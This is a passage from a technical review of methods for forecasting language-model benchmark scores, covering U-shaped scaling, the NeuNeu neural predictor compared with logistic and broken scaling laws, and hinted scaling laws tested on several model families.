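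Measuring loss on different text changed the models' positions along the horizontal axis but not their scores. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 50%. Their losses might be 2.9 and 3.0 on web text, but 2.0 and 1.4 on code. At equal accuracy, the model with the higher loss seems to make better use of its language modelling, so the RedPajama model looks better when loss is measured on web text and the C4 model looks better when it is measured on code.

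Training on C4 probably prepares models poorly for predicting code. In a separate experiment, models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone scored no better than chance on coding and maths tasks.

The choice of validation text can determine which training data seem better, which is a serious problem for a developer comparing datasets. A law that predicts scores directly from compute avoids this problem, but it still needs separate intercepts for models trained on different data.

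### The same task in two experiments

Even with the same validation text, a task can behave differently in another experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the models from Gadre and colleagues with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, using the ten tasks that both projects had tested. They measured the loss of all the models on C4. Three of the ten tasks showed different trends:

- MMLU scores rose in both experiments, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter differed greatly.
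- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first experiment and followed a clean curve in DataDecide.
- BoolQ had a visible trend in the first experiment but appeared trendless in DataDecide.

The experiments differed in model architecture, prompts and answer format. Gadre and colleagues also used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA, which raises the accuracy of random guessing. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

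A simpler explanation for BoolQ is that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. If accuracy rises by 10 points when the loss falls by 1, models whose losses differ by at most 0.2 should differ in accuracy by at most 2 points. Ordinary noise can hide a difference that small, but not the 10-point rise across a wider range. This may also help explain why Truong and colleagues, who also used DataDecide, found no useful trend on BoolQ. They attributed this to the questions being similar in difficulty, and both explanations could be right.

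A faulty test can also make a trend disappear. Gadre and colleagues ran at least some of their experiments with software that had wrong answers in its key for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Lourie, Hu and Cho left SocialIQA out of their analysis.

Krajewski and colleagues present their direct law as evidence against such claims of unreliability. It predicted twelve benchmarks well, and it fitted eight of them when the researchers retrained their models on C4. But they held the training recipe fixed, chose popular benchmarks and left out runs that scored close to chance. They accept that scores on collections of mixed tasks can have steps or reversals, and that a law applies only to the data mixture it was fitted on. Their results show that prediction can work under controlled conditions, which is compatible with irregular scaling on many of the 46 tasks.

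### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, first released in October 2024, Wu and Lo (2025) tried to explain why some scores stay flat and then rise sharply. They objected that researchers who fit a sigmoid usually include models past the point where the sharp rise begins, so the curve only has to continue a rise that has already started.

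The objection is fair in general, but weaker against the study by Ruan and colleagues, one of those it names. They fitted their curve to models trained with at most about 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs for arithmetic and 8.4 × 10²² for Persian questions. Wu and Lo place the take-off on similar tasks at about 6.3 × 10²² and 2.0 × 10²³ FLOPs respectively, both above those limits. Some efficient models may have started to improve earlier, though, since training compute is only a rough guide to ability.

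They tested 56 models. For each question, they divided the probability a model gave to the correct option by the total it gave to all the listed options. The score is −(1 − p)², where p is that share, and it is a variant of the Brier score used to grade forecasts. A model scores 0 if it puts all of that probability on the correct option, and −0.56 if it splits it evenly over four options. Like task loss, this score can improve before accuracy does.

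Next they ranked the questions by the average score of the models below the take-off point, and divided them into ten groups from easiest to hardest. On the hardest questions, scores first fell with scale and then rose, which gives a U shape. On the easiest, they rose, fell, and then rose steadily. An invented example with two halves of a test, using accuracy for simplicity, shows how this can produce a flat average:

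| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| Second | 44% | 10% | 27% |
| Third | 38% | 16% | 27% |
| Largest | 70% | 34% | 52% |

A sigmoid fitted to the first three totals would predict 27% for the largest model. The separate columns are more informative because both were changing before the total did.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain distractions. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow without external energy, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold", which would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot". A slightly better model may learn to answer the familiar version of a question before it learns to handle the negation. For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which performance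 worsens as larger models overfit, then improves again in still larger ones.

The ranking may create part of the pattern. The researchers used the same smaller models to rank the questions and to draw the curves, so questions that those models got right by luck ended up in the easy group. A cleaner test would rank the questions with one set of models and draw the curves with another.

The pattern also depends on the measure and the task. When accuracy was used instead of the Brier score, the hard questions no longer showed a clear U shape, because accuracy stayed close to zero. When p was the probability of the correct answer among all possible text, the decline disappeared for arithmetic and Persian questions. Three tasks on which performance did not improve suddenly, including ARC and HellaSwag, never showed the pattern.

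This fits the explanation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025). They argue that forecasting multiple-choice accuracy requires predicting how the probabilities of both the right option and specific wrong options change with scale.

### Forecasting the take-off

Wu and Lo turned their finding into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich, which uses only models below the take-off point:

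1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Plot the average Brier score of the easy group against log C and fit a polynomial of degree 5, which can bend several times.
3. Do the same for the hard group with a polynomial of degree 2, a parabola.
4. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
5. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models, then shift it so that the average prediction for those models is correct.

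The last step is reasonable because the Brier score and accuracy were closely correlated, at 0.99 on MMLU and 0.88 on Persian questions.

The paper compares the new method with the pooled sigmoid law. On MMLU, only the new method predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, the sigmoid's forecast looked decent but missed the acceleration. On an analogy-recognition task where accuracy had been falling slightly, the sigmoid predicted a flat line, while the new method predicted a rise but overestimated it. The paper charts these results without giving average errors, so they can't be compared with the errors of the other laws.

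Some of the success comes from choosing curves that build in a rise. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and then flatten has to turn upwards, whether or not the models' actual scores do. The researchers chose the polynomial degrees because they already expected a U shape for hard questions and a final rise for easy ones. Forecasts were poor with degree 7 for the easy group, or with degree 4 or 6 for the hard group. A simpler version using only the parabola beat the sigmoid on MMLU and Persian questions but lost to it on arithmetic.

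*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the method for using retrospective data to set the difficulty levels and the take-off point. The take-off point is the more serious problem, because the researchers located it by looking at the full accuracy curve, whereas smaller models' answers are enough to rank the questions by difficulty. When the researchers stopped the fit earlier, most of the forecasts kept a similar shape. That makes the method more plausible, but a developer who sees only flat scores still can't tell whether a take-off is coming.

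A U-shaped average can also come from differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained small models on a counting task many times at each size. Average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider, but among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, it improved steadily. The dip therefore came from a change in how often training succeeded. A developer with one run per size couldn't tell such a dip from a real decline in ability.

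### The assessment in 2026

Reversals still occur in recent models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested four families of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Overall scores mostly rose with size, but the paper found 375 cases of inverse scaling on individual subtasks. These made up only 3% to 4% of comparisons in three families and 9% in the fourth. In 87% of the family and subtask combinations with at least one such case, the curve changed direction, which no sigmoid can do.

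*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports more favourable results. For models with 14 to 600 million parameters, performance on every task followed a single monotonic curve against validation loss, whether the models were trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it. However, the models were small, and a monotonic curve can still be too flat or too steep to extrapolate.

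In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie and colleagues still don't consider laws for benchmark scores reliable. They repeat the 39% figure and conclude that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. They also argue that these laws have the same tuning problems as loss laws, plus others that come from later training stages and the tests themselves.

They get around the problem by comparing models by loss. They rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. They checked this with two versions of the transformer, the standard language-model architecture, and found that accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both. The check used tasks on which small models already show a signal, such as ARC-Easy, so it provides little evidence about the irregular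 tasks.

If the assumption holds, a developer can choose between two architectures by comparing how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, without forecasting a benchmark score. But the developer still can't predict the score from this, because equal losses can give equal scores even on a task where a lower loss gives a worse score. The approach also fails when the training data change, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama showed, and Lourie and colleagues accept that small experiments are then of limited use in predicting large-scale results.

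A developer who needs the score for such a task should first plot the small models' results on it and check that they follow a trend, as Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend. If the models score at chance, one remedy is to give them hints. For irregular curves, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to make the forecast, arguing in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple formula can cover all the patterns.

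## A neural network tested against the logistic law

Hu and colleagues first released their network, NeuNeu (short for "neural neural scaling laws"), in January 2026. It uses data from the early part of a training run to predict the model's benchmark scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law, the sigmoid that turns loss into accuracy in the two-step law.

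NeuNeu can forecast a model's performance only after that model has completed part of its training, a fifth of the run in these tests, so it doesn't predict a large model from small ones alone. A developer could use the forecast to decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start one. For the largest target, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, a fifth of the run takes roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about seven times the compute of the largest run in NeuNeu's training data.

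### From past scores to a forecast

For each forecast, the network gets three kinds of input:

- the model's accuracy on the task at past checkpoints
- the amount of compute between each checkpoint and the next, called the gap
- the probabilities that the model's latest checkpoint gives to the correct tokens in a sample of 256,000 tokens of web text.

Suppose a model scored 50%, then 60% after one more unit of compute, and we want to predict its score five units later. The network gets the pairs (50%, 1) and (60%, 5), each containing a score and the compute gap to the next score. It never gets the model's parameter count or total compute. Hu and colleagues use relative gaps so that patterns learned from small models can carry over to larger ones.

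They include the token probabilities because models with the same average loss can distribute their errors differently. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 50% and 50%, and another gives them 90% and 28%, the average loss is 0.69 for both. This difference might matter for some benchmarks. They use probabilities instead of losses because a loss has no upper limit, and the network also made better forecasts with probabilities.

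Four convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values, condense the 256,000 probabilities into 256 numbers. A small transformer then combines these with the scores and gaps. The whole network has 19.5 million parameters and makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop.

The network predicts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the future score. The median is the forecast, and the outer two form an 80% interval. Training minimises the pinball loss summed over all five percentiles.

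To get more examples from each run, the researchers cut it off at different points and used every later checkpoint as a target. They also dropped 40% of the past scores at random and added each dropped score's gap to the one before it. This prepares the network for runs with missing or unevenly spaced evaluations.

### The runs used for training and testing

The training data come from DataDecide, the collection used in several experiments described earlier. Hu and colleagues took models of six sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 of its 25 datasets. That gave them 144 runs with 66 tasks each, or 9,504 accuracy curves. Training the network took about two GPU-hours.

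They tested it on four kinds of unseen run.

| Test | Runs | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Six DataDecide models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus | Initial parameters and data order |
| New dataset | Six DataDecide models trained on C4 | Training data |
| New family | Five Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B | Training data, architecture and size |
| New tasks | All 18 of these runs | 13 tasks left out of the network's training |

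The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. OLMo-Hybrid-7B combines the attention layers of a transformer with recurrent layers, which process text in order and keep a running summary of it.

The first test is narrower than it looks because five of the six runs with a new seed ended early, so forecasts for them don't reach the scores of finished models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) explain in *DataDecide* that they stopped the second and third seeds of every model below 1 billion parameters after 25% of the planned compute.

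The count of 66 tasks is also misleading, because it appears to include 57 MMLU subjects and only nine other benchmarks. The published errors reproduce both headline averages almost exactly if MMLU is counted 57 times. About 11 of the 13 tasks left out at random would then be MMLU subjects, so most of the "unseen" tasks were probably new subjects from a familiar benchmark. NeuNeu still had a lower error on the unseen tasks than logistic laws fitted directly to them, which is useful because a logistic law can't make forecasts for a task without data.

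### Results by benchmark

The next table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. "Constant" always predicts the task's average accuracy in the training data. NoLoss is a version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities, so its only inputs are past scores and gaps. The broken law is a more flexible formula than the sigmoid, and LC-PFN is a general model of learning curves. The last row weights MMLU by its 57 subjects.

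| Benchmark | Constant | Logistic | Broken law | LC-PFN | NoLoss | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
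| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SocialIQA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Winogrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 66 tasks | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

NeuNeu had the lowest error on every benchmark except BoolQ. Its lead doesn't depend on MMLU's weight in the average. If the ten benchmarks were weighted equally, NeuNeu's average error would be 1.8 points and the logistic law's would be 3.6.

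An average error of 2 points is hard to reduce much further. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter runs differing only in random seed could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

The table is less informative about the irregular tasks that motivated the work. On BoolQ, the benchmark that appeared trendless in DataDecide, NeuNeu was still off by 5.3 points, slightly more than the broken law. The paper doesn't report errors separately for tasks whose scores fall or change direction. All the tasks are classification tasks, so the results may not apply to writing programs or long answers.

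Hu and colleagues trained five copies of each neural predictor and found that NeuNeu's lead was larger than the variation between copies. That variation doesn't show how much the lead might change with different test runs, and there were only 18.

### What the logistic law had to work with

The comparison favoured the logistic law in one respect. The law predicts the score at a future checkpoint from the loss at that checkpoint, which a forecaster would normally have to estimate. Hu and colleagues supplied the true loss, whereas the only information about the future they gave NeuNeu was the amount of compute still to come.

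In another respect, the law was at a serious disadvantage. The researchers fitted one curve per task to all 144 training runs and applied it unchanged to the test runs. This is the pooled law with loss in place of compute, so any two runs with the same loss got the same forecast on a given task. The neural predictors, by contrast, were given the first 20% of each test run's own scores.

A run-specific intercept would have incorporated the same scores into the logistic law's forecasts. Suppose the shared curve predicts a score of 40% at the loss a run has reached after a fifth of its training, and 50% at its final loss. If the run actually scored 46% at the first point, we can shift the curve up by 0.25 on the logit scale to match, which raises the final forecast from 50% to 56%. If it scored 34% instead, the same method would lower the final forecast to about 44%.

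The paper doesn't report a logistic law with such an intercept, but two results give good reason to expect that one would help. On ARC-Easy, the shared curve predicted scores that were too high for a 150-million-parameter model and too low for a 1-billion-parameter one, and an intercept can correct an error that persists through a run. In the Sloth experiments, family intercepts also made the pooled law much more accurate on average.

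The results for NoLoss also suggest that a run's own history matters most. NoLoss had no loss data, yet it beat the logistic law on all ten benchmarks except Winogrande. Over the 66 tasks, replacing the logistic law with NoLoss lowers the error from 3.6 to 2.1 points, and adding token probabilities lowers it to 2.0. The first change accounts for more than 90% of the improvement.

That change has two parts, however. NoLoss is given the run's past scores, and it isn't limited to a sigmoid. Hu and colleagues emphasise the second, arguing that restrictive formulas hold back existing scaling laws. Their experiment can't separate the two, because it doesn't test a restrictive formula that uses the run's past scores. It also leaves out the simplest forecast based on those scores, which is to repeat the latest one.

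The same explanation fits the logistic law's errors on new families. They were about four times as high on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid as on new random seeds, which the paper presents as a catastrophic failure on new architectures. But five of the six runs in that test were Pythia models, which are transformers. Their training data and sizes also differ from those of the DataDecide models, and a shared curve can't adjust to any of these differences. A shifted curve might have had much lower errors.

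### Do the token probabilities help?

The token probabilities cut the forecast error roughly in half on PIQA, from 1.4 to 0.7 points, and by almost as much on HellaSwag. On MMLU they reduced it by only 0.1 points.

To test whether the detail in those probabilities matters, Hu and colleagues trained another version of the network, called Average, on the mean probability at each checkpoint. Its error over the 66 tasks was about 2.2 points, slightly higher than the network's error with no loss data. They conclude that averaging discards information that a more powerful predictor could use.

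The design of this version weakens that conclusion. It applies the same linear formula to the mean probability at each past checkpoint and averages the resulting vectors, which is equivalent to averaging the probabilities over the whole observed part of the run. The network's input therefore doesn't show whether the probabilities were rising quickly or had levelled off, whereas NeuNeu gets those from the latest checkpoint. A fairer version would use the mean probability at the latest checkpoint. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of NeuNeu's small advantage over NoLoss comes from information about individual tokens and how much from information about the current loss.

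### A formula with more bends

If the sigmoid's shape were the main problem, a more flexible formula should do better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several power laws smoothly. Hu and colleagues used the version with a single break, or change of slope:

error = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here x is a constant divided by the loss, so it rises as the model improves. The parameter a is the error that would remain as x grows without limit. On logarithmic axes, the part of the error above a has a slope of −c₀ well before the break at d and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A larger f makes the slope change more gradual.

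If c₀ is 0 and c₁ is 0.5, the error stays flat at first, like that of a model guessing at random. Well past the break, each fourfold increase in x halves the part of the error above a. If c₀ is 0.5 and c₁ is −0.8, the error falls and then rises again, which no sigmoid can represent. The general law has one factor in brackets for each break. With enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the law.

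In the tests by Caballero and colleagues, the broken law gave the best forecasts on 75% of language tasks, and none of the four older formulas was best on more than 10%. Three of those four can't form an S-curve on ordinary axes, and the tests didn't include the logistic law.

The broken law was no more accurate overall than the logistic law. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic law. It was more accurate on BoolQ, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA but less accurate on the other six benchmarks. On MMLU it did slightly worse than predicting a constant.

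Hu and colleagues gave the broken law the true future loss, fitted one curve per task and withheld the test run's scores, as they did for the logistic law. Its error on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid was also about four times as high as on new seeds. So a more flexible formula didn't help when every run had to share the same curve. This is evidence against the sigmoid's rigidity being the main problem, but it isn't conclusive, since extra parameters can also make extrapolation less stable.

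### A general model of learning curves

LC-PFN, released in 2023, is a transformer trained on artificial learning curves. Given the start of a real curve, it predicts the rest without further fitting. Hu and colleagues used it without retraining and gave it the first 20% of each test run's scores, but no losses.

LC-PFN had a lower error than the logistic law on seven of the ten benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, where its error was half as large. It did worse on MMLU, which is why its average error over the 66 tasks is slightly higher. If the ten benchmarks were weighted equally, its average error would be 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic law. Its errors also didn't rise sharply on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid.

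This is further evidence that a run's own scores are useful, because LC-PFN was not trained on language-model runs. NoLoss used the same scores and did better than LC-PFN on all ten benchmarks, so training on real language-model runs also seems to help.

### Choosing between runs

A developer often needs to know which of two runs will end with the higher score. Hu and colleagues gave the neural predictors the first 20% of both runs and compared the final scores they forecast. NeuNeu picked the better run for a given task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

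The logistic law's curve for a task always moves in one direction, so if accuracy rises as loss falls, the law predicts that the run with the lower final loss will do better. Its rate of 63.7% means that final loss alone, even when known exactly, is a weak guide to which run does better on a particular task.

NeuNeu's 76.6% is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include the obvious rule of picking the run that is already ahead. A simple rule worked well for Magnusson and colleagues, who ranked datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models and correctly predicted about 80% of the comparisons between 1-billion-parameter models. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried made better decisions for the same compute.

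The two percentages measure different things, since the DataDecide figure uses averages over ten benchmarks, which are less noisy than single tasks. A 150-million-parameter model in DataDecide takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter one, whereas NeuNeu requires 20% of each run. Ranking small models therefore takes less compute as a first step in choosing a dataset.

NeuNeu's intervals also help with such decisions because they show a developer which forecasts are uncertain. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, and NoLoss's contained 74.6%, so both are slightly too narrow. Coverage that is good on average can still be poor for some kinds of run. For example, intervals could be too wide on DataDecide models and too narrow on a new family.

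### A later test on loss curves

A test by other researchers was less favourable to the network without loss data. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting methods the first 20% of real training runs and measured how much their forecasts improved on simply repeating the last value. They scored this improvement as skill, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast.

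| Method | 150 pretraining runs | 150 fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| NoLoss | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Best general-purpose language model | 0.70 | 0.65 |

NoLoss and LC-PFN rank in the opposite order from the earlier test, probably because these runs record training loss, whereas Hu and colleagues trained NoLoss on benchmark accuracy. LC-PFN learned from a broad range of artificial curves, so the change would have affected it less. The language models also had access to each run's settings, its description and parts of its code. The result shows that a predictor trained on one kind of curve may transfer poorly to another, but it doesn't contradict NeuNeu's accuracy on benchmark scores.

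Zhao and colleagues also found that similar runs in the training data can make a predictor look much better than it is. Another neural predictor, NCPL, had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same set of experiments as the test run, and 0.28 when it didn't. NeuNeu's tests on new seeds and on C4 may have the same problem, because its training data included other DataDecide models of the same sizes, built with the same recipe. The tests on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid are therefore a better guide to how NeuNeu would perform on a developer's own model.

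## Making the benchmark easier so that small models score

On a hard benchmark, small models may get almost nothing right, and a sigmoid fitted to scores near zero is extremely sensitive to small changes in them. Suppose a test has free-form answers, so the floor is 0, and one small model scores 1% while another with ten times the compute scores 2%. The curve through both scores predicts about 14% for a model with a thousand times the compute of the second. If the second model had scored 3%, the prediction would be about 47%.

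The forecast moves so much because the logit changes quickly near zero. Going from 2% to 3% accuracy raises the logit by 0.42, and extending the line by three more factors of ten multiplies that change by four. But a difference of one percentage point can easily be luck. On a test with 250 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 2% will often score anywhere from 1% to 3%. If both small models score exactly zero, any curve that starts to rise beyond them fits perfectly.

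*Hinted Scaling Laws*, which a group at Stanford University published in November 2026, makes the test easier by giving every model some help with each problem. The researchers measure how each model's score rises with the amount of help, fit one law to all the scores, and use it to predict how a larger model will do with no help.

### Three kinds of hint

The amount of help is the hint level, H. At H = 0, the test is the original benchmark. The researchers tried three ways of raising it:

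- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, so H = 0.3 means the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. H is the share of words left visible.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the smaller model writes.

The logits in the third method are the raw scores that a language model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The logit of a benchmark score is a separate quantity. The method adds H times the teacher's raw scores to the small model's own. Suppose the small model scores the right token 2 points lower than a wrong one, while the teacher scores it 3 points higher. If these are the only two options, the chance of choosing the right token is 12% at H = 0, 38% at H = 0.5 and 73% at H = 1. As H grows, the teacher's scores dominate the sum, and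 every small model approaches the same accuracy.

Hints help with forecasting only if they separate models that score the same without them. To show this, the researchers tested a deliberately bad method that gives the model the correct answer with probability H. Two models that both score 0% without hints both score 50% at H = 0.5, even if one is far closer to solving the problems. They prove that if the hinted score depends only on H and the unhinted score, the hinted scores can't improve the best possible forecast.

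For the same reason, they tried to keep the final answer out of the worked solutions. Otherwise, with masking, H would be little more than the chance that the answer is visible. They were less thorough on GSM8K, where they removed the final answer line from every solution but blanked out other occurrences of the answer only for truncation, so some masked solutions could still contain it.

### Adding the hint level to the sigmoid

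The law that the researchers fit, which they call the floored sigmoid, is

score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or, for some model families, of parameter count. A is the ceiling and L is the sigmoid's lower limit. The max makes the predicted score the larger of the sigmoid and a constant floor F. With L = 0, A = 1 and F = 2.5%, for example, the predicted score stays at 2.5% until β₁C + β₂H + β₃ reaches about −3.7, and then follows the sigmoid. The floor allows for models that solve an occasional problem but show no trend.

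The slope on compute, β₁, is the same at every hint level, so we can estimate it from the hint levels where scores are well above zero. Suppose we also test the two small models from the opening example with half of each solution visible.

| Model | No hint | Half the solution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 20% |
| Second, ten times the compute | 2% | 35% |

For simplicity, we can set F and L to 0 and A to 1. The logits of the hinted scores rise by 0.77 for the tenfold increase in compute. A line with that slope through the average of the two unhinted logits gives a forecast of 17% for the large model. If the second model had scored 3% without hints, the forecast would be 21%, whereas the same change raised the ordinary sigmoid's forecast from 14% to 47%. An error of one point in a hinted score also has little effect. If the second model had scored 36% when given half the solution, the forecast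 would be 20%.

The shared slope assumes that a hint is worth the same multiple of compute to every model. In the example, giving half the solution raises the logit as much as a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The assumption fails if larger models are better at using hints, because the hinted scores then rise faster than the unhinted ones and the forecast is too high. The forecast can also be too low. If the true slope without hints were 1.0 instead of 0.77, the large model would score 32%, nearly twice the forecast.

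The floor makes the law depend even more on this assumption. When the small models' unhinted scores sit at F, they show only that the sigmoid is below F at that scale. The hinted scores must then determine the curve's position as well as its slope, so the law extrapolates both from small models to large ones and from easy tests to the real one.

The researchers checked the assumption by mapping which combinations of scale and hint level gave the same accuracy. If the assumption held exactly, these combinations would form parallel straight lines, one for each accuracy level. They roughly did, most closely with logit mixing. With masking, the clearest deviations were among the small Delphi models that scored near the floor, where the forecast depends most on the assumption.

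Fitting all the scores with one surface increased the error moderately. The joint law has six parameters, and its mean absolute error on the scores it was fitted to was 3.1 points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Separate curves for every model and hint level had errors of 1.8 and 1.6 points, but they used between 42 and 102 parameters. With logit mixing, both approaches had an error of 1.7 points.

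### The Delphi ladder and the other families

The most informative test used Delphi, an open model ladder from the Marin project. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the ladder has 88 training runs with the Qwen3 architecture: 81 small runs of various sizes at seven compute budgets, and seven larger runs for testing forecasts. The largest run used 10²³ FLOPs to train a model with 25 billion parameters.

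The Stanford researchers started with one Delphi model at each of ten compute budgets. They trained two more models at each of the seven smallest budgets, using different random seeds, and three at each of two new budgets. This gave them twelve budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. They averaged the scores over the seeds at each budget before fitting.

The other four families are released models that their developers had already post-trained. The researchers knew the models' sizes but had no ladder of models trained on one data recipe, so a forecasting error could come from the law or from changes in the recipe. The table shows the combinations in the main results.

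| Family | Models or budgets | Benchmark | Scale measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 12 | GSM8K, 256 problems | Compute |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | AIME 2025 and 2026, 60 problems | Parameters |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | AIME 2025 and 2026, 60 problems | Parameters |
| Qwen3 | 6 | Humanity's Last Exam, 176 questions | Parameters |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | Humanity's Last Exam, 176 questions | Parameters |

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. The researchers used only free-form text questions for which they could generate a correct worked solution, so their 176 questions are probably easier than the full set.

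They fitted the joint law to the smallest models of each family at eleven hint levels, then used it to forecast the larger models' unhinted scores. For most tests, they averaged the forecasts of two laws, one fitted to truncation and the other to masking. The baseline was a two-parameter sigmoid with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, fitted separately for each family to the same small models' unhinted scores.

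### How accurate were the forecasts?

The hinted laws had a median error of 4.3 points for the largest model in each family, compared with 21 for the baseline. In the main results, the average of truncation and masking was more accurate in 17 of 19 comparisons. These comparisons come from only five combinations of family and benchmark, refitted with different numbers of small models, so they aren't independent.

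The baseline's largest error was 88 points, on AIME. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but the model scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

On Delphi, truncation and masking were less convincing. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high. Their average did well because the errors happened to cancel, which they might not on another ladder. Truncation also helped the weaker models little. Even with the whole solution except the answer in the prompt, Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12%.

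Logit mixing worked better. The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was given the worked solution and prompted to solve the problem another way. The law fitted to Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. Across nine fits that used different numbers of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, in a fit whose biggest model used 0.03% of the target model's compute.

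The baseline's forecast on Delphi was too high when it was fitted to only the three smallest models, which used at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and 13 points too low when it was fitted to all the models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The first result is in a figure caption in the paper, and the second is in the text. Adding a few models that still scored near zero therefore changed the forecast from too high to too low, much as the opening example would suggest. With models up to 10²² FLOPs added, the forecast was still 12 points too low.

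### Noise from training runs

Logit mixing was much less accurate without the extra seeds. With only the original run at each budget, its average error over the nine fits rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Hints can't remove this kind of noise, because they provide more scores per model but no more models. If one small run turns out unusually well, its scores are likely to be high at every hint level. Averaging over eleven levels then removes little of the error, and the lucky run may make the fitted slope steeper. A developer could easily reduce the noise by training three copies of a model at 10²⁰ FLOPs, which takes only 0.3% of the target's compute. But a developer who applies the method to an existing ladder with one run per size should expect errors closer to 10 points than to 3.

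The target is also a single run. All nine fits predict the same model's score, so they show that the forecast is fairly stable, but not how far off it might have been for another 10²³-FLOP model trained with a different seed.

### Was the baseline too weak?

The main results exclude any combination in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. (The researchers must have counted scores near the floor as zero, because the small Delphi models got between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems right.) The second exclusion makes sense for a method designed to help with scores near zero, but it removes the cases where an ordinary sigmoid has the most nonzero scores to fit. The median errors therefore don't show how hinting compares with the baseline on benchmarks in general.

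The exclusion may not always have made the hinted laws look better, though. One excluded combination was Qwen3 on AIME, where the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models scored about 13% and 37%. A sigmoid through those two scores predicts 97% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 75%. The baseline would have missed by 22 points because the family levels off well below 100%.

A simpler baseline, which assumes that the largest model will only match the largest one in the fit, would have been harder to beat than the sigmoid. We can apply it to the published scores for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on AIME and for Qwen3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Starting from two fitted models and adding one at a time gives 11 forecasts, with a median error of about 8 points. These scores are only part of the data, but they suggest that the sigmoid, with a median error of 21 points, is less accurate than assuming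 no progress. The hinted laws' error of 4.3 points is still lower than the baseline's, but by a much smaller margin.

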